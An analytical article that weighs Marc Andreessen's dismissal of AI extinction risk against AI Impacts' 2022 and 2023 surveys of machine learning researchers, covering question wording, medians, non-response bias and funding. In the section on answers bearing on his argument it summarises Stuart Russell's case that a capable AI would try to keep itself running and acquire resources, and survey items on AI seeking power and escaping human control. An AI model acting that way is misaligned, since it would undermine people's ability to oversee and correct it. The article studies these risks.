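# Marc Andreessen's dismissal of AI extinction risk and the surveys of AI researchers

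## What did Andreessen say, and how are the surveys used against him?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A small number of researchers and philosophers had written about it for decades before it became front-page news in spring 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. On 30 May 2023, several hundred AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. One week later, the American investor Marc Andreessen (2023) called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" in *Why AI Will Save the World*.

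People on all sides of this dispute cite p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term started among the rationalists, a loose online community interested in reasoning under uncertainty, and spread widely in 2023. Some people use it to mean extinction by a given date, and others any permanent loss of control. Others assume that someone first builds a machine smarter than humans. Two people can therefore give the same figure but believe quite different things. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said less than 0.01%. The research group AI Impacts has asked large samples of machine learning researchers versions of the question, and in its 2022 and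 2023 surveys the median respondent gave about a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Critics often cite that figure in response to dismissals like Andreessen's.

Andreessen is a software entrepreneur and investor, not a machine learning researcher. He co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely popular web browser, co-founded Netscape, and in 2009 started the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, with Ben Horowitz. The firm holds two AI funds worth billions, according to The New York Review of Books. *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, introduces him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

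### The argument of the essay

Andreessen told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). The essay, about 7,000 words long, describes at length the benefits he expects from AI, then addresses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four but accepts the last, saying there is "no question" that AI will make life easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments.

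Andreessen's main argument about extinction is that AI cannot want to kill anyone. Animals, including humans, fight for survival because billions of years of evolution built the drive into them. He argues that AI has no such history and wants nothing, because it is mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control. He says it will no more come alive than your toaster will. He therefore calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", a philosopher's term for ascribing to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as a colour to Tuesday. He is claiming that the idea makes no sense, which is a stronger claim than that murder by AI is improbable in the way a large asteroid strike is.

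The strongest form of Andreessen's argument is that people readily attribute minds to things that talk, and that anyone who expects software to acquire a survival instinct or a lust for power has to explain where it would come from. Natural selection gave wolves their survival instinct, but it is much less obvious what would give one to a program that predicts text.

The argument has two weaknesses, however. First, Andreessen does not show that evolution is the only source of goal-directed behaviour. Engineers train AI systems against an objective, and whether this produces goals in any sense that matters has to be settled by evidence, not by definition. Second, a catastrophe does not require malice. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from another venture capital firm, repeats the standard example of a machine that is told to maximise paperclip production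 and, without hating anyone, converts all available matter, including people, into paperclips. The example is exaggerated, but it illustrates the difference between "AI does not want to kill you" and "AI will not kill you". Andreessen's point about evolution supports only the first claim.

He also argues from history, which requires no theory of minds. He says every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, by which he means a contagious belief that the new thing would destroy society or the world. He points to the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old scares about cars ("the devil wagon"), elevators (said to cause brain fever) and recorded sound (said to harm babies). He traces the even older fear of a creation that turns on its maker from Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films. If predictions of doom have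 failed this often, people have some reason to discount the next one.

Andreessen grants that many technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic may contain a legitimate concern. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published margin notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome and, if so, where those people are in the archive. We can't work out how often warnings fail from a collection of failed ones. A correct prediction of human extinction could never be added to the record, because nobody would be left to add it.

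Andreessen's remaining objection is about method. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says the only answer he gets is that he can't prove it won't happen. His complaint is stronger because some of his opponents propose drastic remedies, which he lists as ranging from a ban on AI development to military airstrikes on data centres. People who ask governments to carry out airstrikes do owe them more than a story. But extinction is hard to test, because the decisive observation would come too late to be of use. His own forecast has the same problem, and he names no observation that would lead him to give up the view that AI is safe.

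Jacobs also points out an inconsistency in Andreessen's essay. Andreessen promises every child an infinitely patient and infinitely compassionate AI tutor, but a few pages later he says that AI is only code and wants nothing. The two claims are compatible if "compassionate" describes only how the tutor behaves, but then an AI could also behave dangerously without wanting anything. Jacobs himself sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone. He shares Andreessen's conclusion but thinks Andreessen never argued for it, and the weakness of the essay is not in itself a reason to fear AI.

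### How he accounts for the experts

Andreessen acknowledges that some of the people worried about AI are "actual innovators of the technology", but he offers several reasons why their views should carry little weight.

He borrows the first from economics, where "Baptists and bootleggers" describes the coalition behind alcohol prohibition in the United States. Baptists sincerely believed that drink was ruining the country, while bootleggers made a fortune once legal sales stopped. In AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that shut out start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is banking reform after 2008, when Congress set out to break the power of the largest banks, which are now much larger. He also counts as bootleggers the academics, think-tank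 staff and campaigners whose salaries or grants depend on alarm, and says there is a whole profession of AI safety experts who are "paid to be doomers".

Andreessen has a different explanation for people who voice fear of AI while they continue to build it. He cites John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. In his view, saying that your work might end the world is a way to claim it is important without seeming to boast, so he advises watching what these people do and ignoring what they say. He also describes concern about AI risk as a Californian cult in the long tradition of apocalyptic movements, one that has drawn in some industry experts and wealthy donors.

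Some of this is plausible. Large companies do sometimes lobby for rules that hurt smaller rivals, and a person whose career depends on a danger is not the ideal judge of its size. But Andreessen has an interest too, since his firm stands to gain if governments leave AI alone, and a reader who discounts everyone with an interest will have very few people left to rely on. Some of his evidence is also weak. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence of people "paid to attack AI" and found a project by researchers already employed at Stanford, who had studied and reported both benefits and dangers. Point Nine complains that the essay is full of ad hominem arguments and that only one sentence, about AI not wanting anything, addresses the issue. That is a little harsh, given his points about history and testing, though Andreessen himself concedes that attacking people's motives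 is not enough.

Surveys of researchers matter here because Andreessen explains concern about AI by the motives of the people who voice it. His explanation can cover chief executives, safety professionals, famous builders with uneasy consciences and a Bay Area subculture. It applies less well to an ordinary academic who works on image recognition and has no grant that depends on alarm. If many people like that also report a serious chance of catastrophe in a survey, he needs another explanation for them. How closely the respondents resemble that academic depends on who answered.

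### Did he ever give a number?

The passage on extinction contains no probability, but a widely consulted online table of p(doom) figures lists Andreessen at 0%, dated 19 June 2024. The entry cites "Among the A.I. Doomsayers", Andrew Marantz's March 2024 article in *The New Yorker*. The June date matches the day an editor of the table looked up the article, and does not mark a statement by Andreessen. The 0% figure therefore came from a magazine article about people who worry about AI, not from anything Andreessen wrote.

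Zero is a fair reading of "category error", since an event that cannot coherently happen has no probability. But one line of the essay is hard to reconcile with that reading. In Andreessen's account, his opponents' case for precaution starts from the point that "people like me cannot rule out future catastrophic consequences of AI". He disputes what they infer from this point but not the point itself. "Near zero" is therefore an interpretation, probably a sound one, and nobody should quote it as his estimate.

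His later statements differ more in emphasis than in substance. Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 he said on a podcast that AI could lead either to a paradise without labour or to an authoritarian hellscape. He can therefore imagine a terrible future with AI, provided that people cause it. That October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), from which Axios quotes the line "All the machines work for us." In November, Lichtenberg (2023) placed him firmly among the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

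In January 2026 his firm re-released a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation about the essay, and still called fears of existential catastrophe "misplaced" in the summary. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), posted in April, makes the newer argument that utopians and doomers both expect change to come faster than the messy reality of eight billion people will allow. This argument is about speed and would hold equally well if AI systems did have goals. In May Andreessen and Rogan (2026) discussed AI agents and public fear in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, and Andreessen expected the long-term effect to be overwhelmingly positive. A month later, in *Beyond P(doom)*, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026) focused on regulation and infrastructure as the main barriers to progress.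 The firm's summaries of these conversations contain neither a probability nor a retraction.

### Where the surveys come in

Replies that name Andreessen mostly leave the surveys out. Point Nine counters him with individual thinkers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. Axios comes closer to contrasting him with the surveyed researchers. It describes him as holding his view with "equal certainty" to the doomers, but the people it contrasts him with are prominent builders such as Hinton, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Garrison Lovely's Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI* mentions both Andreessen and the 2022 survey but doesn't use the survey against him. It presents Andreessen as a famous booster and uses the survey to show how strange it is that people who advance AI think it might cause the apocalypse.

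People use the surveys more against doubters in general than against Andreessen in particular. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with the 2022 survey and concludes from it that fears of an unprecedented disaster are "widespread in this field". Readers thus largely draw the direct contrast between Andreessen and the median researcher themselves.

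Andreessen denies that AI will decide to kill people, but the broadest question in the surveys covers extremely bad outcomes however they come about. A researcher who fully agreed with his toaster comparison could still answer 5% if she feared what terrorists or governments might do with AI, a danger Andreessen accepts. Even allowing for this difference, someone who cites the surveys against him might be making any of three claims, which need very different amounts of support.

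The most modest claim drawn from the surveys is that concern about extinction reaches well beyond a fringe. Supporting it takes only a fair count of how many researchers are concerned, whether or not they are right. Andreessen already partly concedes the claim, since he says the supposed cult has attracted "not just fringe characters". A fair count could still undermine his picture of the worry as a subculture with a few distinguished converts.

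A bolder claim is that near-certainty of safety is overconfident. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, comes close to this when she calls it "an important signal" that most AI researchers do not find the destruction of humanity strongly implausible. BreezyScroll quotes her as saying that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is the more telling result. On this reading, the exact percentage matters much less than whether the researchers know something that should make a confident outsider less confident. Andreessen could reply that many people can share the same confusion, and in principle he would be right. But he relies on consensus himself when it supports his argument. His case for the benefits of AI begins with what he calls the "most validated core conclusion of social science", that intelligence improves people's lives.

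The most demanding claim is that the risk really is about 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* states that the median view among thousands of researchers puts at least a 5% chance on extinction or something similar. Treating that opinion as a measure of the danger assumes that people who build AI systems can also estimate the odds of an unprecedented event, and that the median answer is close to the truth. This extra step is unnecessary in a dispute about category errors, but it matters a great deal for policy. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction equals 400 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance equals 800,000. A government deciding how much to spend on precautions, or how much progress to give up for them, would want to know which it faced.

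## What were the researchers asked, and what did they answer?

The 5% figure comes from two online surveys. Researchers answered the first in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out and ten months before Andreessen's essay, and the second in October 2023, four months after the essay. AI Impacts had run a very similar survey in 2016, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% then too.

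Katja Grace and her colleagues drew their sample for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) from researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. They randomly assigned these researchers either to their own survey or to another team's. They contacted about 4,271 people and got 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. The questionnaire took about 15 minutes. AI Impacts warned respondents that many of the questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked only for their "current best guesses".

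The 2023 survey was much larger. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team added four publication venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the Journal of Machine Learning Research), found email addresses for 20,066 authors and eventually offered everyone $50 to take part. About 1,600 of the addresses didn't work. Of the authors they could reach, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. In both years, most people ignored the invitation, which would bias the results if their views differ from those of the people who replied.

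### The questions

Both surveys use the concept of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. A machine that outperforms every programmer but can't wire a house doesn't meet this definition.

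Respondents then had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and say how good or bad its overall long-run effect on humanity would be. They divided 100% among five categories: extremely good, good overall, roughly neutral, bad overall, and extremely bad. The example of an extremely good outcome was a rapid rise in human flourishing, and the example of an extremely bad one was human extinction.

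The answers assume that HLMI will arrive, so someone who gives it an even chance of ever arriving, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, puts the overall risk from HLMI at 2.5%. The question also sets no deadline, and it mentions extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, writes that in retrospect it seemed ambiguous how bad an outcome the question meant, so she added two questions that name extinction.

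One of them, the general question, is about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other, the control question, is about the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI systems causes the same thing. In 2023 the team added a version of the general question with a limit of 100 years. None of the three assumes that HLMI will exist. The survey software picked at random which of them a respondent saw, and nobody saw more than one. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these results:

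| Question | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 | Answers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 5% | 5% | 9% | 38% | 2,704 |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 1,321 |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 661 |
| The same from AI, within 100 years | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | 655 |

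The control question has the highest numbers, which is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. In 2022 each of the two questions had only about 150 answers, and Grace suggested that the gap might exist because different people answered them. But the gap came back in 2023 with several times as many answers, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. AI Impacts also mentions the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than the vaguer claim that includes it. However, the difference is smaller than the medians make it look. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them give at least 10%. That share was 47% on the general question and 51% on the control question.

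A second oddity is that in 2023 the five-category question produced a mean of 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes, while the general extinction question produced 16.2%. Nearly everyone answered the five-category question and a random subset got the general one, so differences between respondents can't explain much of the gap. The five-category question should have produced the higher mean, because "extremely bad" should include extinction and the question assumes that HLMI exists, which should raise the estimate. The layout may be responsible, since people who must split 100% among five boxes may assign less to the worst one than people who fill in a single blank.

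### How far apart the answers were

Researchers can disagree widely and still have a median answer of 5%. Suppose that ten of them answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 80%. The median is the middle of the ordered list, which is 5%. The mean is the total divided by ten, which is 15%. Only two of the ten answered 5%, and the other answers range from impossible to probable. If the person who answered 80% changes her answer to 20%, the mean drops to 9% but the median stays at 5%.

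In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it a 0% chance. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) adds that 9% of respondents put the chance at 50% or higher, up from 3% in 2016. In 2023, one in ten respondents gave such an outcome at least a 25% chance.

So a quarter of the 2022 respondents gave the same figure that the online table of p(doom) estimates lists for Andreessen. Someone who cites the survey against him should mention these respondents, because they show that his conclusion is common among people who publish machine learning research. But they may not share his reasons. A researcher can enter 0% because she thinks the idea is confused, trusts engineers to fix problems as they come up, or rounded down. Grace suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent.

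The median also doesn't reflect some changes over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%. The mean on the general extinction question barely moved, from 15.7% to 16.2%, so these declines don't show that researchers became less worried.

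The median and the mean suit different purposes. The median is the middle respondent's answer, and a few extreme answers don't shift it. A government that gave every respondent's estimate equal weight would arrive at the mean, but a minority who answer 50% or 90% raise it a lot. Medians can also mislead when read together. Each respondent's five answers had to total 100%, but the five medians for 2023 add up to only 75%, because the person in the middle on one category is usually not in the middle on the others.

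In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These worried optimists were about a third of all respondents, and more than half of the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They don't look much like Andreessen's Baptists or bootleggers. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

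### Answers that bear on his argument

One survey question comes closer to Andreessen's argument than the questions about probabilities do. AI Impacts showed some respondents a summary by Stuart Russell of why advanced AI might be dangerous. Russell argues that a capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources because both help it finish its task, and that people may have specified that task badly. His concern is not that machines will become conscious. Andreessen's toaster comparison leaves out this source of self-preservation, which does not depend on evolution.

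Of the 1,322 researchers who answered in 2023, only 5% said Russell's argument did not describe a real problem, and another 9% said the problem was unimportant. More than half called it very important or among the most important in the field. They had just read an argument for the danger and none against it, which probably made them rate the problem as more important. But only 31% thought it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it was less valuable.

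Andreessen could find support elsewhere in the same survey. When AI Impacts asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents chose "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Respondents also rated eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043, and taking actions to gain power was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not. They worried most about what people would do with AI. On a list of eleven harms over the next thirty years, 86% considered false information such as deepfakes a substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups making weapons such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share of respondents who called it an extreme concern.

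Andreessen and the respondents are therefore fairly close on misuse, but they disagree about how much risk remains apart from it. The control question comes closest to measuring that remaining risk, because it covers only disasters caused by humans' inability to control AI. Its median answer is the highest of the four.

### Common misquotations

Between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 38% is from the question that nearly everyone answered. The 51% is from a question with 661 respondents, so it represents about 340 people. In 2022, the control question had 162 answers and a median of 10%. People often claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction, but that figure refers to half of the people who answered a particular question.

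Others misread the median answer, a 5% chance of catastrophe, as meaning that 5% of researchers expect catastrophe. AI Impacts explicitly corrects this error and points out that such a finding would be much less alarming than the actual result.

Writers also tend to leave out the word "disempowerment." *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, gives researchers' mean "extinction risk" within 100 years as 14.4%. The question covered permanent and severe disempowerment too, so a respondent who expects humans to survive under the lasting control of machines could have answered 30% while thinking extinction very unlikely. Grace accepts that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote in other kinds of catastrophe. The median of the same 655 answers was 5%, so a writer who cites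 the mean reports a risk almost three times as high as one who cites the median.

In 2023, respondents were randomly assigned one of three versions of the extinction question, and 2,637 of them, or 95%, answered. Sceptics are therefore also wrong to conclude, when only a few hundred people answered a given version, that everyone else skipped the question. Random assignment makes each result noisier but doesn't bias it. Small samples are a bigger problem for 2022, when the general question had just 149 answers. Chance alone can easily move a share of 149 answers by eight percentage points, compared with about three for the 1,321 answers of 2023.

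### Earlier and later surveys

The 2023 results first appeared as a preprint in January 2024. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. It covers both surveys, and the medians are unchanged.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part. The median respondent gave a 2% chance to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts warns against a direct comparison, because Zhang's team reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI. The lower figure is a reason not to treat 5% as the field's fixed estimate. But it does little to support Andreessen's position, because at least half of the respondents still gave a chance of 2% or more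 to something he considers incoherent.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon". They were still unpublished in March 2026, when the creator of a question on the betting site Manifold extended its deadline to wait for them. The question, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), let users bet on whether the median would rise above 5%.

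*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a separate survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said a slower pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said a faster one would. Support for slowing down may have grown since then, but the surveys also asked different questions, one about slowing or stopping frontier AI and the other about the best pace for the whole field, and they may have reached different kinds of researchers.

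## Do the answers represent the field?

AI Impacts' figures come from researchers who had published at a leading machine learning venue and responded to an emailed survey. Critics doubt that these respondents represent AI researchers in general. Some say almost nobody answered the question about extinction, others say worried people were more likely to reply, and others say the questions, the choice of conferences or the funding biased the results.

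### The 4% charge

Sundin (2023) points out in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that AI Impacts invited 4,271 researchers in 2022 but only 162 answered the question about losing control of AI. Half of those, 81 people, gave at least a 10% chance. He divides 162 by 4,271 and reports a response rate of 4%.

The division is correct, but the result isn't a response rate, because most of the 4,271 never had the chance to answer that question. Suppose a pollster gives each of 900 people one of three questions at random, and everyone answers. Each question then has about 300 answers. A critic who divided 300 by 900 would wrongly conclude that two-thirds of the people refused to answer. The response rate for the 2022 survey is 17%, which is already low enough to worry about.

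Random assignment explains the number of answers less fully in 2022 than in 2023. The two extinction questions received 311 answers in 2022, partly because AI Impacts asked them of only a subset of respondents. People who had taken part in an earlier survey also got their old questions again rather than randomly assigned ones. Grace and colleagues also report that only 73% of respondents (536 of 738) finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023.

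If the people who quit in 2022 were mostly sceptics, the published figures are too high. In the worst case, where all of them would have given less than a 10% chance, the share who gave at least 10% on the control question would fall from 50% to about 36%, assuming that people quit at the same rate whichever question they were due to get. The five-category question had 559 answers, a quarter of them 0%. Even if the other 179 respondents had all entered 0%, zeros would make up 43% of the total, and the median would still be above zero. For 2023, AI Impacts calculates that the medians would stay at 5% even if the least worried respondents were the ones who left.

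Sundin is right about some of the people who quoted the survey. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in The New York Times that over 700 academics had answered the question, more than four times the real number. Campaigners also tended to quote the control question, which had the higher median.

### Who replied and who didn't

Few people who started the 2023 survey dropped out, but 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached never answered a question. Their views are unknown, and the completion rate gives no information about them.

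Grace first cites the invitation, which gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. According to AI Impacts, the 2022 invitation mentioned neither risk nor artificial general intelligence. Recipients could still have worked out that the survey covered risk, since the 2023 emails named the organisers and linked to past surveys. But most people had to open the survey to learn what it asked, and 3,270 did. Of these, 492 left without answering a question. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. If all 492 left because they found the subject silly, and all would have put the chance of extinction below 10%, then a 40% share of respondents putting it at 10% or more would become 34% of everyone who opened the survey.

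The team also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. The sample therefore overrepresents academics, men and junior researchers.

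Underrepresented groups would skew the results only if their views differed, and mostly they don't seem to. The median on the extinction questions was 5% in both industry and academia. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, so a more balanced sample might have shown slightly more worry. But these comparisons can't show whether, among academics of similar age and citation count, those who think AI risk is nonsense were more or less likely to reply.

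The most useful evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10% chose "a great deal". Among those who chose "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little", the median answer to the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Among those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal, it was 9%.

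This doesn't fit well with Andreessen's explanation that the concern comes from sincere believers and people paid to raise the alarm, since someone who can't remember thinking about the subject is neither. He could reply that such people had absorbed a panic from the news, but the median answer was already 5% in 2016 and in summer 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It is harder to rule out that they absorbed it from films.

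The same evidence does less to show that committed sceptics took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them because he disliked their focus on existential risk. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part to say why. Only 12 did, and two objected to the research's likely effects, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace doubts that principled refusals are common, but 12 replies out of tens of thousands of invitations are too few to tell. She concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change.

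### How far non-response could move the numbers

Suppose AI Impacts invites 1,000 researchers, 15% reply, and 40% of those who reply give at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These percentages are roughly those of the 2023 survey. Of the 150 researchers who reply, 60 are this worried. The true share among all 1,000 is 6% if none of the 850 who didn't reply are this worried, and 91% if all of them are. Without further assumptions, it could be anywhere in that range.

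To narrow the range, we have to assume how much more likely worried researchers are to reply than others. In a discussion of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used three times as likely as an example. If worried researchers make up a share *p* of the replies and are *k* times as likely to reply as others, they make up *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)) of everyone invited. With *p* at 40% and *k* at 3, that is 0.4 / 2.2, or about 18%.

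| How likely worried researchers are to reply, compared with others | Reply rate of the worried | Reply rate of others | Worried share of everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 12% | 18% | 50% |
| Equally likely | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 20% | 13% | 31% |
| 3 times as likely | 33% | 11% | 18% |
| 6 times as likely | 60% | 10% | 10% |

The largest gaps in response rates between demographic groups were around 1.5 to one. Opinions about a topic the invitation didn't mention probably didn't have a much stronger effect on who responded, so a true share between about 30% and 50% seems reasonable. This range is a judgement, and someone who thinks many recipients recognised the survey could defend a lower figure.

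The 5% median is sensitive to fairly small differences in response rates. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If those people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, only about half of the researchers invited would hold that view, and with any larger gap the true median would be below 5%.

It is much harder to argue that the worried researchers are a fringe. For them to make up only one in ten of those invited, 60% of them would have to have replied, compared with 10% of the rest. Their share of those invited can't be below 6%, because that many replied and said they were worried.

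A poll at Harvard shows what a strongly self-selected sample can look like. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March 2026 talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Kestin and Soares used AI Impacts' general extinction question but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the talk. Their median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers who got the original question in 2023. Beforehand, 93% also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement.

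Self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap between the audience and the researchers. The added assumption probably raised the estimates, AI had advanced a good deal since 2023, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. But AI Impacts' respondents were very different from this audience. In 2022, a quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and in 2023, two-thirds expected more good than harm. People enthusiastic about the subject clearly didn't dominate the survey, although a comparison this crude could easily miss a milder bias.

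### Wording and scope

Dietterich complained that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher takes for granted. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

That warning is fair for the five-category question, but the three questions that name extinction don't contain the assumption, and their medians were no lower. The survey also asked about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality, and half of the 2023 respondents rated these before any mention of extinction. Seeing those dangers first could still have made them more pessimistic.

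Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encourages "baseless speculation" because it doesn't specify how or when AI would cause extinction, or how capable the AI would be. He also thinks such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. Grace responds that the public should know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

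Leaving out the mechanism lets respondents count every route to disaster, including ones the organisers didn't think of, but two people who answer 10% may have different scenarios in mind. One may imagine a machine that escapes human control, and the other a government that uses AI to rule forever. The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" makes such differences more likely. Grace chose it to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive, but she concedes that "extinction" may bring to mind quite different causes from "disempowerment". The answers show how many researchers take some such catastrophe seriously, but not how many agree with any particular argument for it.

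Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that AI Impacts left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics, whose authors spend much of their time on the harms of AI. She also suspected that busy senior people would ignore the invitation, as she did herself. They did reply less often, but their answers hardly differed. Her objection about the ethics conferences is harder to answer, because even after AI Impacts went from two venues to six in 2023, all six were mainly technical. Authors from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest, but a survey of "AI researchers" that included ethicists might find more concern about discrimination and less about extinction. This matters less for the dispute with Andreessen, because he says people misunderstand the work of the technical researchers.

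Other surveys of technical researchers give some idea of how much the population and the wording matter. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked authors at computational linguistics conferences whether decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population answered, and a nuclear-scale war needn't end humanity, so the result isn't a direct check on the 5%. It does show that a substantial minority took an AI catastrophe seriously, though a clear majority didn't consider one even plausible.

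### Who paid for the survey

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Critics suspect that the money influenced the questions. Their suspicion resembles Andreessen's argument about people who stand to gain from alarm, but it applies to the people who ran the survey rather than those who answered it.

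Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to the respondents. She finds it odd to think that the team would spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to please its funders. She adds that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction from AI, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

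Her first point isn't entirely reassuring, since funders' interest in the subject may be what makes the money easy to find. But funders can't answer for the 2,778 respondents. They are more likely to affect which questions get asked, and critics can check those because the team published the full questionnaire. The team also registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised answers. The strength of Dietterich's objection to the wording doesn't depend on who paid for the survey.

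### A larger survey with a different question

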